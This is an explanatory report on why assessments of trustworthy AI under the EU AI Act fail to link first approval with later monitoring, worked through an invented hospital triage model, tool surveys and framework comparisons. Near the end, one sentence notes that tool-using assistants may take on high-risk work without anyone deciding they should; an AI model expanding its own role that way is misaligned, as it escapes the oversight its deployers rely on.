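# Why assessments of trustworthy AI do not connect from first approval to later monitoring

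## What it means for an assessment to connect with later monitoring

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that meets requirements such as safety, robustness, fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. An assessment examines whether a particular AI system meets them. Companies, auditors and public authorities carry out assessments at different points in a system's lifecycle, from design and data collection through testing and release to use, updating and retirement. Before release, a developer may run tests, fill in a checklist or apply for a certificate. After release, the developer or customer may track error rates on a dashboard.

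After an AI system is first approved, developers may retrain it, customers may reconfigure it, and the cases it handles may shift, which specialists call drift. Checking whether the system still deserves its approval means comparing its present behaviour with what the developer showed at the start. An assessment connects with later monitoring when that comparison is possible and can justify a decision to keep, correct or withdraw the system. The values, thresholds and measuring conditions from the first assessment form the baseline for the comparison.

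### From a principle to a number

The list of requirements that shaped European law comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 people from technology companies, non-governmental organisations and universities. It presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a consultation on a draft drew more than 500 comments. The group held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019).

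Those three words are too broad to test. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, traces how the group narrowed them. It first named four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It then translated these into seven requirements:

- technical robustness and safety
- protection of privacy, with sound governance of data
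- transparency
- human agency, and oversight by people
- fairness, which includes diversity and non-discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

The group also wrote an assessment list. CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published* explains that the list should help verify that a system meets each requirement. Using the list is voluntary, and developers assess their own systems. Someone still has to choose a metric (a defined way of turning a property into a number), set an acceptance threshold, collect evidence and decide whether the system meets the requirement.

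The remaining steps use an invented example, a model that sorts emergency patients into urgent and not urgent. Its provider, the company that developed it and sells it under its own name, tests it on 4,000 patients, of whom 400 are urgent. The model flags 360 of the 400 urgent patients, so its sensitivity (the share of urgent patients it flags) is 0.90. It leaves 3,240 of the 3,600 non-urgent patients unflagged, so its specificity (the share of non-urgent patients it leaves unflagged) is also 0.90. It flags the other 360 by mistake, so half of its 720 flags are false alarms. The provider has declared a minimum sensitivity of 0.85. The model flags 51 of the 60 urgent patients aged over 80, so its sensitivity for that group is exactly 0.85.

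The model's deployer, a hospital, sees 100 patients a day, 10 of them urgent. If the model works as well there as it did in the test, it misses one urgent patient a day. If its performance fell to the declared floor, it would miss three every two days.

| Step | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Prevention of harm | Fairness |
| Requirement | Technical robustness and safety | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
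| Metric | Sensitivity among all urgent patients | Sensitivity among urgent patients over 80 |
| Threshold | At least 0.85 | At least 0.85, if the floor also covers this group |
| Evidence | 360 of 400, or 0.90 | 51 of 60, or 0.85 |
| Decision | Pass | Pass with nothing to spare |
| Monitoring | Sensitivity among the hospital's own urgent patients | The same, for those over 80 |

Each row requires a choice that the rows above it do not determine. For example, the provider could have measured safety by overall accuracy, the share of all patients sorted correctly. The model's accuracy is 0.90, but a model that flagged nobody would also score 0.90, because 3,600 of the 4,000 patients are not urgent. The figure of 0.85 is a judgement about how many missed patients are tolerable and does not come from the 2019 guidelines. The provider has not yet decided whether it should also apply to the oldest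 patients as a separate group, where one more miss would have lowered the result to 0.83.

Assessing some requirements produces few numbers. The evidence for accountability, for example, may be a complaints procedure and a named person who answers for the model. Monitoring then means checking that the procedure still exists and that people use it.

Ferrario defines a system's trustworthiness profile as the list of requirements it is committed to meeting, and its trustworthiness level as a summary of how well it meets them at a given time. The level can make change easy to see, but a single summary could also hide a decline among patients over 80 if performance improved among younger patients. Assessors therefore need to keep the separate figures as well.

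### Three linked devices in the EU AI Act

European Union law requires parts of this chain. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk and sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions the provider specifies, is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of AI in products, and CV-sorting software as an example of a sensitive use.

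The Act's preamble discusses the expert group's seven requirements, and Articles 8 to 15 turn several of them into obligations. These obligations cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The articles match the requirements only loosely; none is devoted to environmental well-being, for instance.

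The law extends these obligations over time in three ways. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements, either through an internal check or with an independent notified body. After release, the provider carries out post-market monitoring, systematically collecting and analysing data from the system's use, including data from deployers, to evaluate its "continuous compliance" with the same requirements. If the system then undergoes a substantial modification, broadly an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, the law treats it as a new system and the provider must assess it again.

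The Act defines conformity assessment and substantial modification by reference to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, and Article 72 uses the same requirements as the standard for monitoring. On paper, the provider monitors what it assessed and reassesses when a relevant change puts the first result in doubt. But assessment and monitoring can measure the same requirement differently. Ferrario finds that the Act refers to levels and metrics throughout but gives no precise way to calculate an overall level of trustworthiness from its parts. A provider might demonstrate accuracy before release by sensitivity on a test set and track it afterwards by counting complaints, but it could not calculate from those two results how much accuracy had changed.

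### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the current dates. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The core rules for high-risk systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

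Harmonised standards could give providers common methods. They are European technical standards, and once one is cited in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that one such standard, on quality management, was published that month. The others were still in development.

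Published sources disagree about when Article 72 (post-market monitoring) and Article 73 (reporting serious incidents) start to apply. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Article 113, which sets the application dates, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter and have no later date of their own, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to them. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats both as applicable since that day, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists no duties for high-risk systems before December 2027.

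The two accounts can both be right. Articles 72 and 73 bind providers of high-risk systems, but Article 6, which defines those systems, is in the postponed Section 1. In slides for the Council, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), European Commission officials argued that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so duties elsewhere in the Act may apply but "do not yet have practical effect". The slides concerned the proposal and used another article as their example, but the final law postpones the same three sections. The wording of Article 72 supports this argument, because providers cannot evaluate continuous compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. Both articles are therefore best read as having formally applied since 2 August 2026 but first binding anyone in practice on 2 December 2027, for Annex III systems, and on 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. A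 court could take another view.

Older systems may remain outside the Act for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble to the Omnibus extends this exemption to later units, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit in time may go on selling the same type and model without a new certificate. A private clinic could therefore buy a triage model in 2029 that has no conformity assessment under the Act, and monitoring would have no legal baseline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026.

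The invented model falls under Annex III, which covers emergency patient triage. If it also counts as a medical device under Annex I, its provider follows the assessment procedure in medical device law. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026) describes a separate proposal that may change this by moving the AI rules for medical devices largely into the device regulations. To keep the example simple, suppose the provider first sells the model after 2 August 2028, under the AI Act as it now stands.

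### Five conditions for a connection

Legal duties at both ends of a system's life do not by themselves make the results comparable. For the figures at approval to support a judgement about the system in use, five conditions have to hold:

1. Both sets of figures describe the same system, or the differences are on record and someone has examined their effect.
2. They capture the same property, measured in a comparable way.
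3. Assessors judge both against the same threshold, or can justify and document a new one.
4. The uncertainty of both figures is known.
5. Someone has a duty to act on the result.

One failure is enough to break the connection. Ferrario sketches a case, also about hospital triage, where the failure concerns the system's identity. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes through an interface that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. Twelve institutions hold licences, so several versions may soon be in use under one name. Without a record of versions and settings, nobody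 can tell which version the approval figures describe.

A lack of comparable measurement is harder to notice. Suppose the hospital in the invented example tracks only the share of patients the model flags, because that number requires no follow-up. If the model performs as it did in the test, it flags 18 of every 100 patients: nine of the ten urgent ones and nine of the other 90. If it later flags eight urgent patients and ten others, the dashboard still shows 18, but sensitivity has dropped to 0.80, below the floor. A hospital that does calculate sensitivity may still get a figure that can't be compared with the test result if a panel of doctors decided who was urgent in the test set, while the hospital counts everyone later admitted to a ward as urgent.

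Many dashboards set their alarm threshold relative to recent performance. An alarm that responds only when sensitivity falls by more than 0.05 from one month to the next would not go off if sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.86 and then to 0.82, even though 0.82 is below what the provider declared acceptable. The alarm may still be useful for detecting sudden faults, but it does not check whether the system still meets the standard used for its approval.

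How much a difference between two measurements means depends on their uncertainty. With 400 urgent patients, the measured sensitivity of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of about 0.87 to 0.93, which lies entirely above the floor of 0.85. For the 60 patients over 80, the interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.92, so the test did not convincingly show that the model meets the floor in this group. If the hospital later measures 0.82 among its oldest patients, that may reflect a real decline, chance, or a shortfall that was there from the start.

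Finally, even a reliable measurement may not lead to any action. Suppose the hospital finds a sensitivity of 0.80 over three months and has good reason to trust the figure. The hospital holds the patient records, while the provider holds the baseline and can retrain the model. Unless one of them is required to report the finding and one is required to correct the model or stop using it, the model will keep missing two urgent patients a day, compared with one for the approved version.

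## What tools exist and which stages they serve

Whoever checks a system in use against its first approval usually starts from what the earlier assessment left behind rather than from raw data, and what it left behind depends largely on the tool the assessor chose. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, keeps a public list of tools called the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It uses "tool" for almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy, from program code to employee workshops, and sorts the entries into technical, procedural and educational tools.

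Sorting tools by what they produce, rather than by what they are made of, is more useful to the person who has to work with the result later. Checklists give answers, software toolkits give numbers, audits give opinions, certificates give a yes or a no, and dashboards give a series of values over time.

### What the next user receives

The expert group's assessment list, published in 2020 as ALTAI, is a checklist that Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) cite in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* as an example of assessment by manual questionnaire. The provider of the triage model could answer a question about accuracy by writing that it tested the model and documented the results, which could be true even if sensitivity were 0.70. A hospital that receives the completed list learns which issues the provider considered. This can be useful, for example if nobody had thought about patients over 80. The hospital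 does not learn the measured value, the threshold or the make-up of the test set unless the provider chose to add them.

AI Fairness 360, an open-source software toolkit from IBM, calculates measures of bias. One is the "equal opportunity difference", the sensitivity for one group minus the sensitivity for a comparison group. The triage model flagged 51 of the 60 urgent patients over 80 (0.85) and 309 of the 340 younger ones (0.91), so the difference is about −0.06. Someone who receives only that figure cannot recover the two sensitivities. Values of 0.75 and 0.81 would give the same difference, although both are below the provider's floor of 0.85. The figure also omits the group sizes, so the recipient cannot see that the result for the oldest patients is based on 60 people. But the code remains available, so the hospital can run the same function on its own patients two years later.

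An audit produces an opinion, usually with some of the evidence attached. Two auditors might look at the same result for the triage model, 51 out of 60 with a wide confidence interval, and disagree about whether it performs adequately for patients over 80. If the report leaves out the auditor's reasoning, a hospital that later measures 0.82 in this group cannot tell whether the approval allowed for such a result.

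Some laws prescribe part of the evidence. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers and employment agencies that use certain automated hiring tools to publish "bias audits", with statistics on how different sex and racial groups fare. Tanigawa-Lau, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) collected and analysed 116 of these audits, every public one they knew of. Each audit gives figures, but only for the groups the auditor reported. Anyone who later wants to know how applicants over 50 fare would need the applicants' records, because totals for sex and race do not show age.

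Certificates and labels compress assessment results the most. The Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label puts a mark on a digital service for consumers to see. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) compared ten governance instruments in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* and found that only this label produces a recognised consumer mark. They argue for independent certification, so they value a simple signal more than someone who has to continue the measurements would. If a certifier had applied the 0.85 floor to the triage model's overall sensitivity, the model would have passed at both 0.90 and 0.86, and the hospital could not tell from the certificate that sensitivity had fallen by 0.04. Other certificates, such as those under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, cover how an organisation manages its AI rather than a particular system, so they can remain valid when the provider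 replaces one model with another.

Dashboards keep the history that the other formats drop. Weights & Biases, for example, is commercial software that logs and plots a model's metrics. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the tools for analysing performance. A plotted series shows when a change began, which can point to its cause, but it does not by itself show what the values mean. If the hospital starts counting only patients who went to intensive care as urgent, measured sensitivity might rise from 0.88 to 0.93 without any change to the model, because these are the most obvious cases. Unless someone also logs the new definition, the chart will appear to show that the model improved.

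An assessor can add the missing details to any of these outputs. For example, a provider can attach its test results to a checklist, and a certifier can publish the figures behind a label. But the formats do not require these details, so the next user has them only if the earlier one thought to include them.

### What the surveys counted

Several research groups have tried to establish which requirements and stages the available tools serve. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count. It covers all 938 tools in the OECD catalogue on 17 July 2025, grouped by their existing labels. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools addressed explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Educational tools were the rarest type. A provider therefore has many tools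 for testing the triage model for bias, but fewer for explaining a single triage decision to a nurse or estimating the model's energy use.

The evidence on stages is much narrower, because Papademas and colleagues examined lifecycle stages only for the 24 entries that are trust or quality marks, about 2.6% of the catalogue. These marks most often address the OECD stages "Verify & Validate" and "Operate & Monitor", and much less often address planning, design and data collection. The paper's abstract makes the same claim about "most tools and certifications", but the stage analysis supports it only for the marks.

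How tools enter the catalogue also affects the counts. Anyone may submit a tool, whether or not they made it. The OECD's software also retrieves popular AI projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. ChatGPT then labels each project by principle, purpose, lifecycle stage and intended user, and the labels are later reviewed. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that they adopted the OECD's labels without recoding them, so their ranking of objectives rests partly on labels that ChatGPT assigned. The OECD removes initiatives that nobody has updated for two years. Its secretariat checks submissions for accuracy and objectivity, yet a disclaimer on the same page states that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed". Presumably the secretariat checks a tool's description but not whether the tool works.

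Not every entry is something an assessor could apply to a system. For example, the OECD's *Mozilla Open Source Audit Tooling (OAT) Project* entry describes a useful plan to survey and classify the tools that auditors need, but it doesn't provide a tool that a hospital could run on a triage model.

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, started from the academic literature instead. They searched Scopus and Google Scholar, found 1,313 different papers and ended with 226 tools that give concrete guidance. They recorded which roles and stages each tool addresses, and counted 82 tools as validated, meaning that their creators had offered at least some evidence of usability or effectiveness. The table shows how many of the 82 address each stage, calculated from the published percentages. One tool can address several stages.

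| Stage | Validated tools | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition (whether to use AI at all) | 14 | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | 27 | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 41 | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 44 | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | 49 | 59.8% |
| Testing | 39 | 47.6% |
| Validation | 42 | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 19 | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 22 | 26.8% |

Many tools cover the middle of the lifecycle, where developers build and test a model, but about half as many cover the stages after it goes into use. Coverage also varies by role. Of the 82 tools, 64 cover developers' responsibilities and nine cover those of end-users, who are the nurses and doctors in the triage example.

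This is compatible with the finding that trust marks concentrate on validation and monitoring, because the two results concern different things. A certification scheme has to examine something that already exists, so it naturally comes late, whereas researchers tend to publish methods for building and testing models. Kuehnert and colleagues may also understate what is available for monitoring. They searched for papers, which commercial monitoring products seldom come with, and they excluded works with a very narrow focus, such as those for one type of model at one stage. The survey could miss a specialised drift detector for both reasons.

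Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, mostly in North America and the rest in Europe, to find out what auditors need. They also collected tools from audit studies, news articles, government reports and web searches. They counted 390 tools in the first version of their paper (February 2024) and 435 in the February 2025 version. The first 390 include 184 tools for identifying and managing standards (75 of them statements of principle), 116 for analysing performance, 43 for discovering harms, 42 for collecting data, 13 for advocacy and 12 that give auditors controlled access to models or data. Some tools belong to more than one group, so these figures add up to more than 390.

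Only two tools in the survey were for communicating audit results, and both visualise datasets. The researchers found no registry of audit reports or other platform for hosting results. This shortage is probably the survey's most important finding for anyone who has to continue an auditor's assessment. Standards and measurement software are comparatively easy to find, but there is very little to help auditors pass on their results in a usable form.

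These surveys can't be pooled to find what share of all tools serves monitoring, because each defines "stage" differently. Ojewale and colleagues divide an audit into stages and treat monitoring as one of several techniques for evaluating accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues divide a system's life into stages and classify each tool by the stage it is about, regardless of when people use it. They give the example of the model card, a short document that describes a model's intended use and performance. End-users may read it after deployment, but Kuehnert and colleagues assign it to statistical modelling because it describes that work. A document that carries test results from the provider to the hospital might therefore not count as a deployment or monitoring tool.

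### Whether people use the tools, and whether the tools work

There is less evidence about how assessors use tools than about which tools exist, but it suggests that they combine pieces from many sources. Ojewale and colleagues cite Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey of 152 audit practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. The people Ojewale and colleagues interviewed often adapted existing tools or built new ones. If two auditors assemble their own methods, the second will have trouble reproducing the first one's figures, even when both are competent and examine the same model.

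Much of the effort goes into work that no tool in the collection supports. One auditor in a government agency said 90% of the job was finding out what a dataset's tables and columns contain, whether it makes sense to join them and which metrics they can yield. Later comparisons need details such as the model version, sampling method and metrics, but practitioners reported that organisations often left these out or disclosed them only in part.

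Evidence that the tools do what their makers promise is also scarce. Kuehnert and colleagues counted 82 of the 226 tools they reviewed as validated (36.3%), which leaves 144 without any evidence of validation (the paper prints 151, but its own percentage gives 144). Even a hypothetical case study or a test of the code counted as validation. For the triage model, a code test could show that a bias toolkit subtracts two sensitivities correctly, but not that hospitals with the toolkit miss fewer urgent patients than hospitals without it.

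*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) reports a similar result from a smaller set of 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools. Most of the evaluations concern usability, meaning whether developers can work with the tool. Few examine whether it changes how they develop AI, and a checklist may be easy to use without changing the finished system.

A tool's popularity is poor evidence that it works. The most popular performance-analysis tool that Ojewale and colleagues found on GitHub was SHAP, which uses a method from game theory to estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. They cite Kumar and colleagues, who argue that these estimates are prone to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a procedure was fair or for telling people how to obtain a different decision. Official guidance still often suggests SHAP, according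 to Ojewale and colleagues, who cite *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), an international review of AI governance tools for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. *Risky Analysis* examined the quality of the tools, including the fairness measures they contain, and proposed ways to build an environment for evaluating them. The OECD's catalogue can hold some evidence of how well tools work, since users can submit accounts of their experience, but these voluntary accounts are much weaker evidence than a controlled test.

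A monitoring baseline has the same weaknesses as the tool that produced it. If the provider measured bias with an unsuitable method, the hospital can repeat the measurement correctly every month and still learn little about bias.

### Covering two stages and linking them

The surveys count how many stages a tool covers, but a tool can cover many stages without linking them, or link the few it covers.

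Only three of the validated tools that Kuehnert and colleagues examined address both value proposition, the first stage, and monitoring. Two of them cover every stage in the table: an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist. Both consist largely of questions. For the triage model, the provider could answer the testing questions by saying that it measured sensitivity, and the hospital could answer the monitoring questions by saying that it tracks the share of patients flagged. The tool would then cover testing and monitoring, but the two figures could not be compared.

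The trust marks address both validation and monitoring, which shows that certifiers consider both important. But Papademas and colleagues only counted labels, so their study cannot establish whether a mark requires the same metric, population and threshold at both points. To find out, a researcher would have to read the criteria of all 24 schemes and check whether the figures from validation reappear as the reference for monitoring. The broader comparison by Papakonstantinou and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do, since it found ongoing monitoring treated inconsistently across ten instruments and "verified almost nowhere".

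A narrow tool can link two stages that it does not claim to cover. For example, a short script that calculates sensitivity from a list of patients would be listed under testing in any catalogue. If the provider runs it before release and the hospital runs it afterwards, with the same rule for deciding who was urgent, the two results are comparable. Counting the stages each tool covers therefore overrates a questionnaire whose answers are not connected across stages, and underrates a simple function that two organisations share.

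Lupo and colleagues came closer to testing for a link, because they looked at what each framework specifies as well as where it applies. From 20,973 search records they selected 13 frameworks for auditing or assuring AI. They graded each from 0 to 5 on three separate aspects:

- governance, which includes whether the framework turns claims into checkable objectives with explicit thresholds
- operations, or what kind of evidence the running system supplies, and how quickly
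- audit, or whether there is a defined method for getting from the evidence to a verdict

At level 1, a framework relies on static documents. Level 2 adds defined controls and roles, but people still collect most of the evidence by hand. Level 3 requires machine-readable formats, and level 4 requires a continuous end-to-end process. Level 5 adds exchange between organisations. Frameworks received credit only for what they specify, so advice to keep a risk register scored lower than a defined structure for one. A high grade on one aspect could not make up for a low grade on another.

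No framework did well on all three of governance, audit and operations. Audit procedures such as SMACTR and capAI typically reached level 2 for audit but only 1 or 2 for operations, because their evidence consists of reports and data sheets. ALTAI and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology usually reached level 2 and sometimes 3 for governance, but 0 for audit, because neither defines how to reach a verdict. Technical proposals did better on operations than on governance. The Hybrid-DLT framework, which stores audit logs on a blockchain, and the SAO framework, which records accountability information in a structured form, typically reached level 3 or 4 for operations and 0 for governance.

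In the triage example, a hospital with only a technical framework of this sort would have a complete, tamper-resistant log of every patient the model sorted, but no minimum of 0.85 to check it against. A hospital with only ALTAI would know that it should care about accuracy for older patients, but would have no log and no rule for deciding when a result is too low.

The grades should be discounted somewhat, because Lupo and colleagues designed the scale around continuous, largely automated assurance and then awarded level 4 to their own framework. A hospital could connect the first approval with current performance without any automation. Every three months its staff could draw a sample of patients, have doctors label them by the provider's original rule, calculate sensitivity and compare it with 0.90 and 0.85. This would rank low for operations on their scale. Their more useful finding,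 which does not depend on a preference for automation, is that the frameworks that set out what to judge are mostly not the ones that collect evidence from running systems, so somebody has to join them.

*From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI in machines and devices such as vehicles and industrial sensors. The largest group, with 11 studies, covered methods for monitoring during operation. Three studies dealt with the integrity of training data or model updates, and one with defining data requirements and checking evidence against them. None of the 27 covered the whole lifecycle.

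The last result proves little by itself, because a single research paper rarely covers everything and a manufacturer could combine several methods. A more serious problem is that the methods hardly connect. None of the 27 studies joined evidence about where the data came from to controls during training and to responses during operation. The review covers only the data side of trustworthiness in embedded systems, so its results are specific to that field. It also relied on one author for the screening and coding.

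Gopinath and colleagues explain why the missing connection matters. Faulty data can enter the training set before monitoring starts and become part of the reference against which the monitor judges new data. The monitor may then miss the fault or notice only a symptom. In Kabashkin's simulation of health monitoring for aircraft hydraulics, gradually drifting sensors reduced recall (sensitivity) from 91.1% to 78.3% over successive rounds of training. Removing the corrupted contributions recovered much of the loss. The reviewers combined several studies to trace the full path from a fault at the source to a monitor that overlooks it, and they say no single study has confirmed that path from end to end.

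In the triage example, suppose the doctors who labelled the provider's test set wrongly marked 30 urgent patients as not urgent, and the model, which learned from the same doctors' labels, flagged none of them. The test set then contained 430 urgent patients, of whom the model flagged 360. Its true sensitivity was 0.84, below the floor, but the baseline records 0.90. If the hospital's doctors tend to make the same labelling mistakes, the dashboard will keep showing about 0.90, matching the baseline, for as long as the model runs. Gopinath and colleagues suggest independent reference data as one way to address this problem. Here, a second panel of doctors could relabel a sample of the original 4,000 cases without seeing the first labels.

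## Defining the system and choosing metrics and thresholds

Relabelling a sample of cases only helps if the provider has already decided what the figures describe and what counts as a good result. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to find later, because repeating the measurement reproduces them.

### The object of the assessment

Someone who says they have assessed "the triage AI" could mean any of four things. The model is the trained program that turns a patient's age, complaint and vital signs into a risk score. The system is the model plus the cut-off above which a score triggers a flag, the software that collects the inputs and the screen that shows the result. The product in its setting also includes the hospital's nurses, records and working habits. The management process is the set of procedures the provider uses to develop, check and correct any of its models.

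A floor means little unless the provider says which level it applies to, because the same 400 urgent patients can give a different result at each level. The model flags 360 of them (0.90). Suppose that in one hospital the records software delivers the vital signs too late for 18 of these patients, so the system flags only 342 in time (0.855). Nurses then dismiss 12 of these correct flags as false alarms, so 330 patients see a doctor quickly because of a flag (0.825). The model and the system meet the floor of 0.85, but the product in its setting does not.

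A certificate for a management process is even less connected to these figures. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for such processes, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official Luxembourg overview, lists it next to ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates. An auditor could rightly certify a provider that sets, reviews and documents its thresholds in an orderly way, even if the provider had set the floor for the triage model at 0.65 and the model scored 0.70. The certificate gives some reason to expect that the provider will notice and correct faults, which a single test of the model does not, but it cannot replace that test. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office found in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the AI Act, so it is not among the standards that support the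 Act.

Evidence may not carry over even between two versions of one product. Ferrario describes officials who want to buy face-recognition systems for two airports from the same vendor. Both systems use the same open-source models and passed the same tests, but one is faster, and the vendor charges much more for it. The officials conclude that the two are the same system because passengers have to queue anyway, but the vendor disagrees. Under Ferrario's criterion, two systems are the same at a given time if they have the same function, trustworthiness profile and trustworthiness level. Speed matters if the vendor's documentation includes it among the profile's commitments.

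Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no auditable test for this question and largely leaves it to sector rules and standards. His criterion makes the dispute easier to settle, but two measured levels will almost never be exactly equal, so someone still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. If a second hospital lowers the triage model's cut-off, for example, the approval figures no longer describe what its nurses see, even though the model is identical.

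### Systems that feed one another

The boundary of a system is harder to draw when its output is another system's input. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, imagines a hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors for its surgical patients:

- System A estimates, before an operation, the patient's risk of major complications or death within 30 days.
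- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches vital signs on the ward and raises an alarm if they worsen. It uses tighter alarm limits for patients whom A rated as high-risk and looser ones for the rest, to spare the staff unnecessary alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

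Each system has passed its own conformity assessment and works acceptably alone. The provider of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Because the provider declared this kind of change in advance, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the same score now refers to a different patient population. Systems B and C may receive inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

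The case is a thought experiment, but the triage model can easily illustrate the same mechanism. Suppose the hospital's bed-planning system reserves one bed for every two flags, because half the flags were correct in the test. Over ten days the hospital sees 1,000 patients, 100 of them urgent. The model raises 180 flags, and the planning system reserves 90 beds for the 90 urgent patients among them. The provider then releases an update that flags 95 urgent patients and 145 others. Sensitivity, the only metric with a declared minimum, rises from 0.90 to 0.95. But the planning system now reserves 120 beds for 95 patients, leaving 25 beds empty while other people wait.

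If the hospital monitored the two systems separately, it would see the triage model improve and the bed planner get worse for no visible reason. To find the cause, it needs a record of which system, and which version of it, supplies each input. Assessing the whole chain would be more thorough, but none of the four vendors in Schnurr's case controls all of it, and he leaves open how to divide responsibility among them.

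### Systems without an assessed purpose

The problem is more basic for general-purpose AI systems, such as chat assistants built on large language models. Schnurr points out that they generally lack an initial conformity assessment that fixes an intended purpose, so there is no assessed baseline for judging later changes. A company that deliberately builds a high-risk tool on such a system becomes the tool's provider and has to assess the tool, but cases in which use shifts gradually are unclear. In one of Schnurr's examples, university teachers use an assistant to draft exam exercises and sample solutions, then grade students' answers by hand against those solutions. It is hard to say whether this counts as one of the educational uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

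A similar problem arises when a triage nurse pastes notes into the hospital's chat assistant and asks which patient should go first. Nobody has set a minimum score or collected a test set for this use, so nobody could tell whether a later score of 0.80 was a decline. The problem is worse with assistants that plan and use tools by themselves, because they may start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that they should.

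Schnurr warns that a low legal threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold, but his practical concern is reasonable. A hospital can create a baseline without waiting for the law to become clear. It can write down the one use it allows, test the assistant on a few hundred past cases whose urgency doctors have judged, and record the assistant's version. If the hospital cannot find out which version it is using, it should not rely on the result for long.

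### From legal duties to metrics

Once the provider has defined the system, it must turn the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into measurable criteria. These articles contain few numbers. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle. The same articles apply to CV-sorting software and to emergency triage, so lawmakers could hardly have set one minimum sensitivity for every system.

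The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which sets out what the European standards bodies are to draft, defines "accuracy" as a system's capability to perform its task. Statistical accuracy is only one of several possible metrics. By that definition, a triage model that flags nobody is inaccurate despite its statistical accuracy of 0.90.

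In measurement research, a metric has construct validity if it measures the property it is named for. This depends heavily on the labels. Suppose the provider wants to avoid paying a panel of doctors, so it counts every patient admitted to a ward as urgent. Of the 4,000 patients in the test set, 500 were admitted. These include 350 of the 400 urgent patients, since the other 50 were treated and went home. The other 150 admitted patients were not urgent; some were frail and had nobody to look after them. The model flags 320 of the 350 and 30 of the 150, or 350 of the 500 in total. Its measured sensitivity is now 0.70 instead of 0.90, although the model and the patients are the same. The new figure partly measures how well the model predicts social circumstances, which is not its task.

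To check validity, a provider can look for differences the metric ignores. Sensitivity, for example, gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a missed fracture. The provider can also compare the metric with another measure of the same property, such as a second panel's judgement, or test whether patients the model missed waited longer or became sicker than those it flagged.

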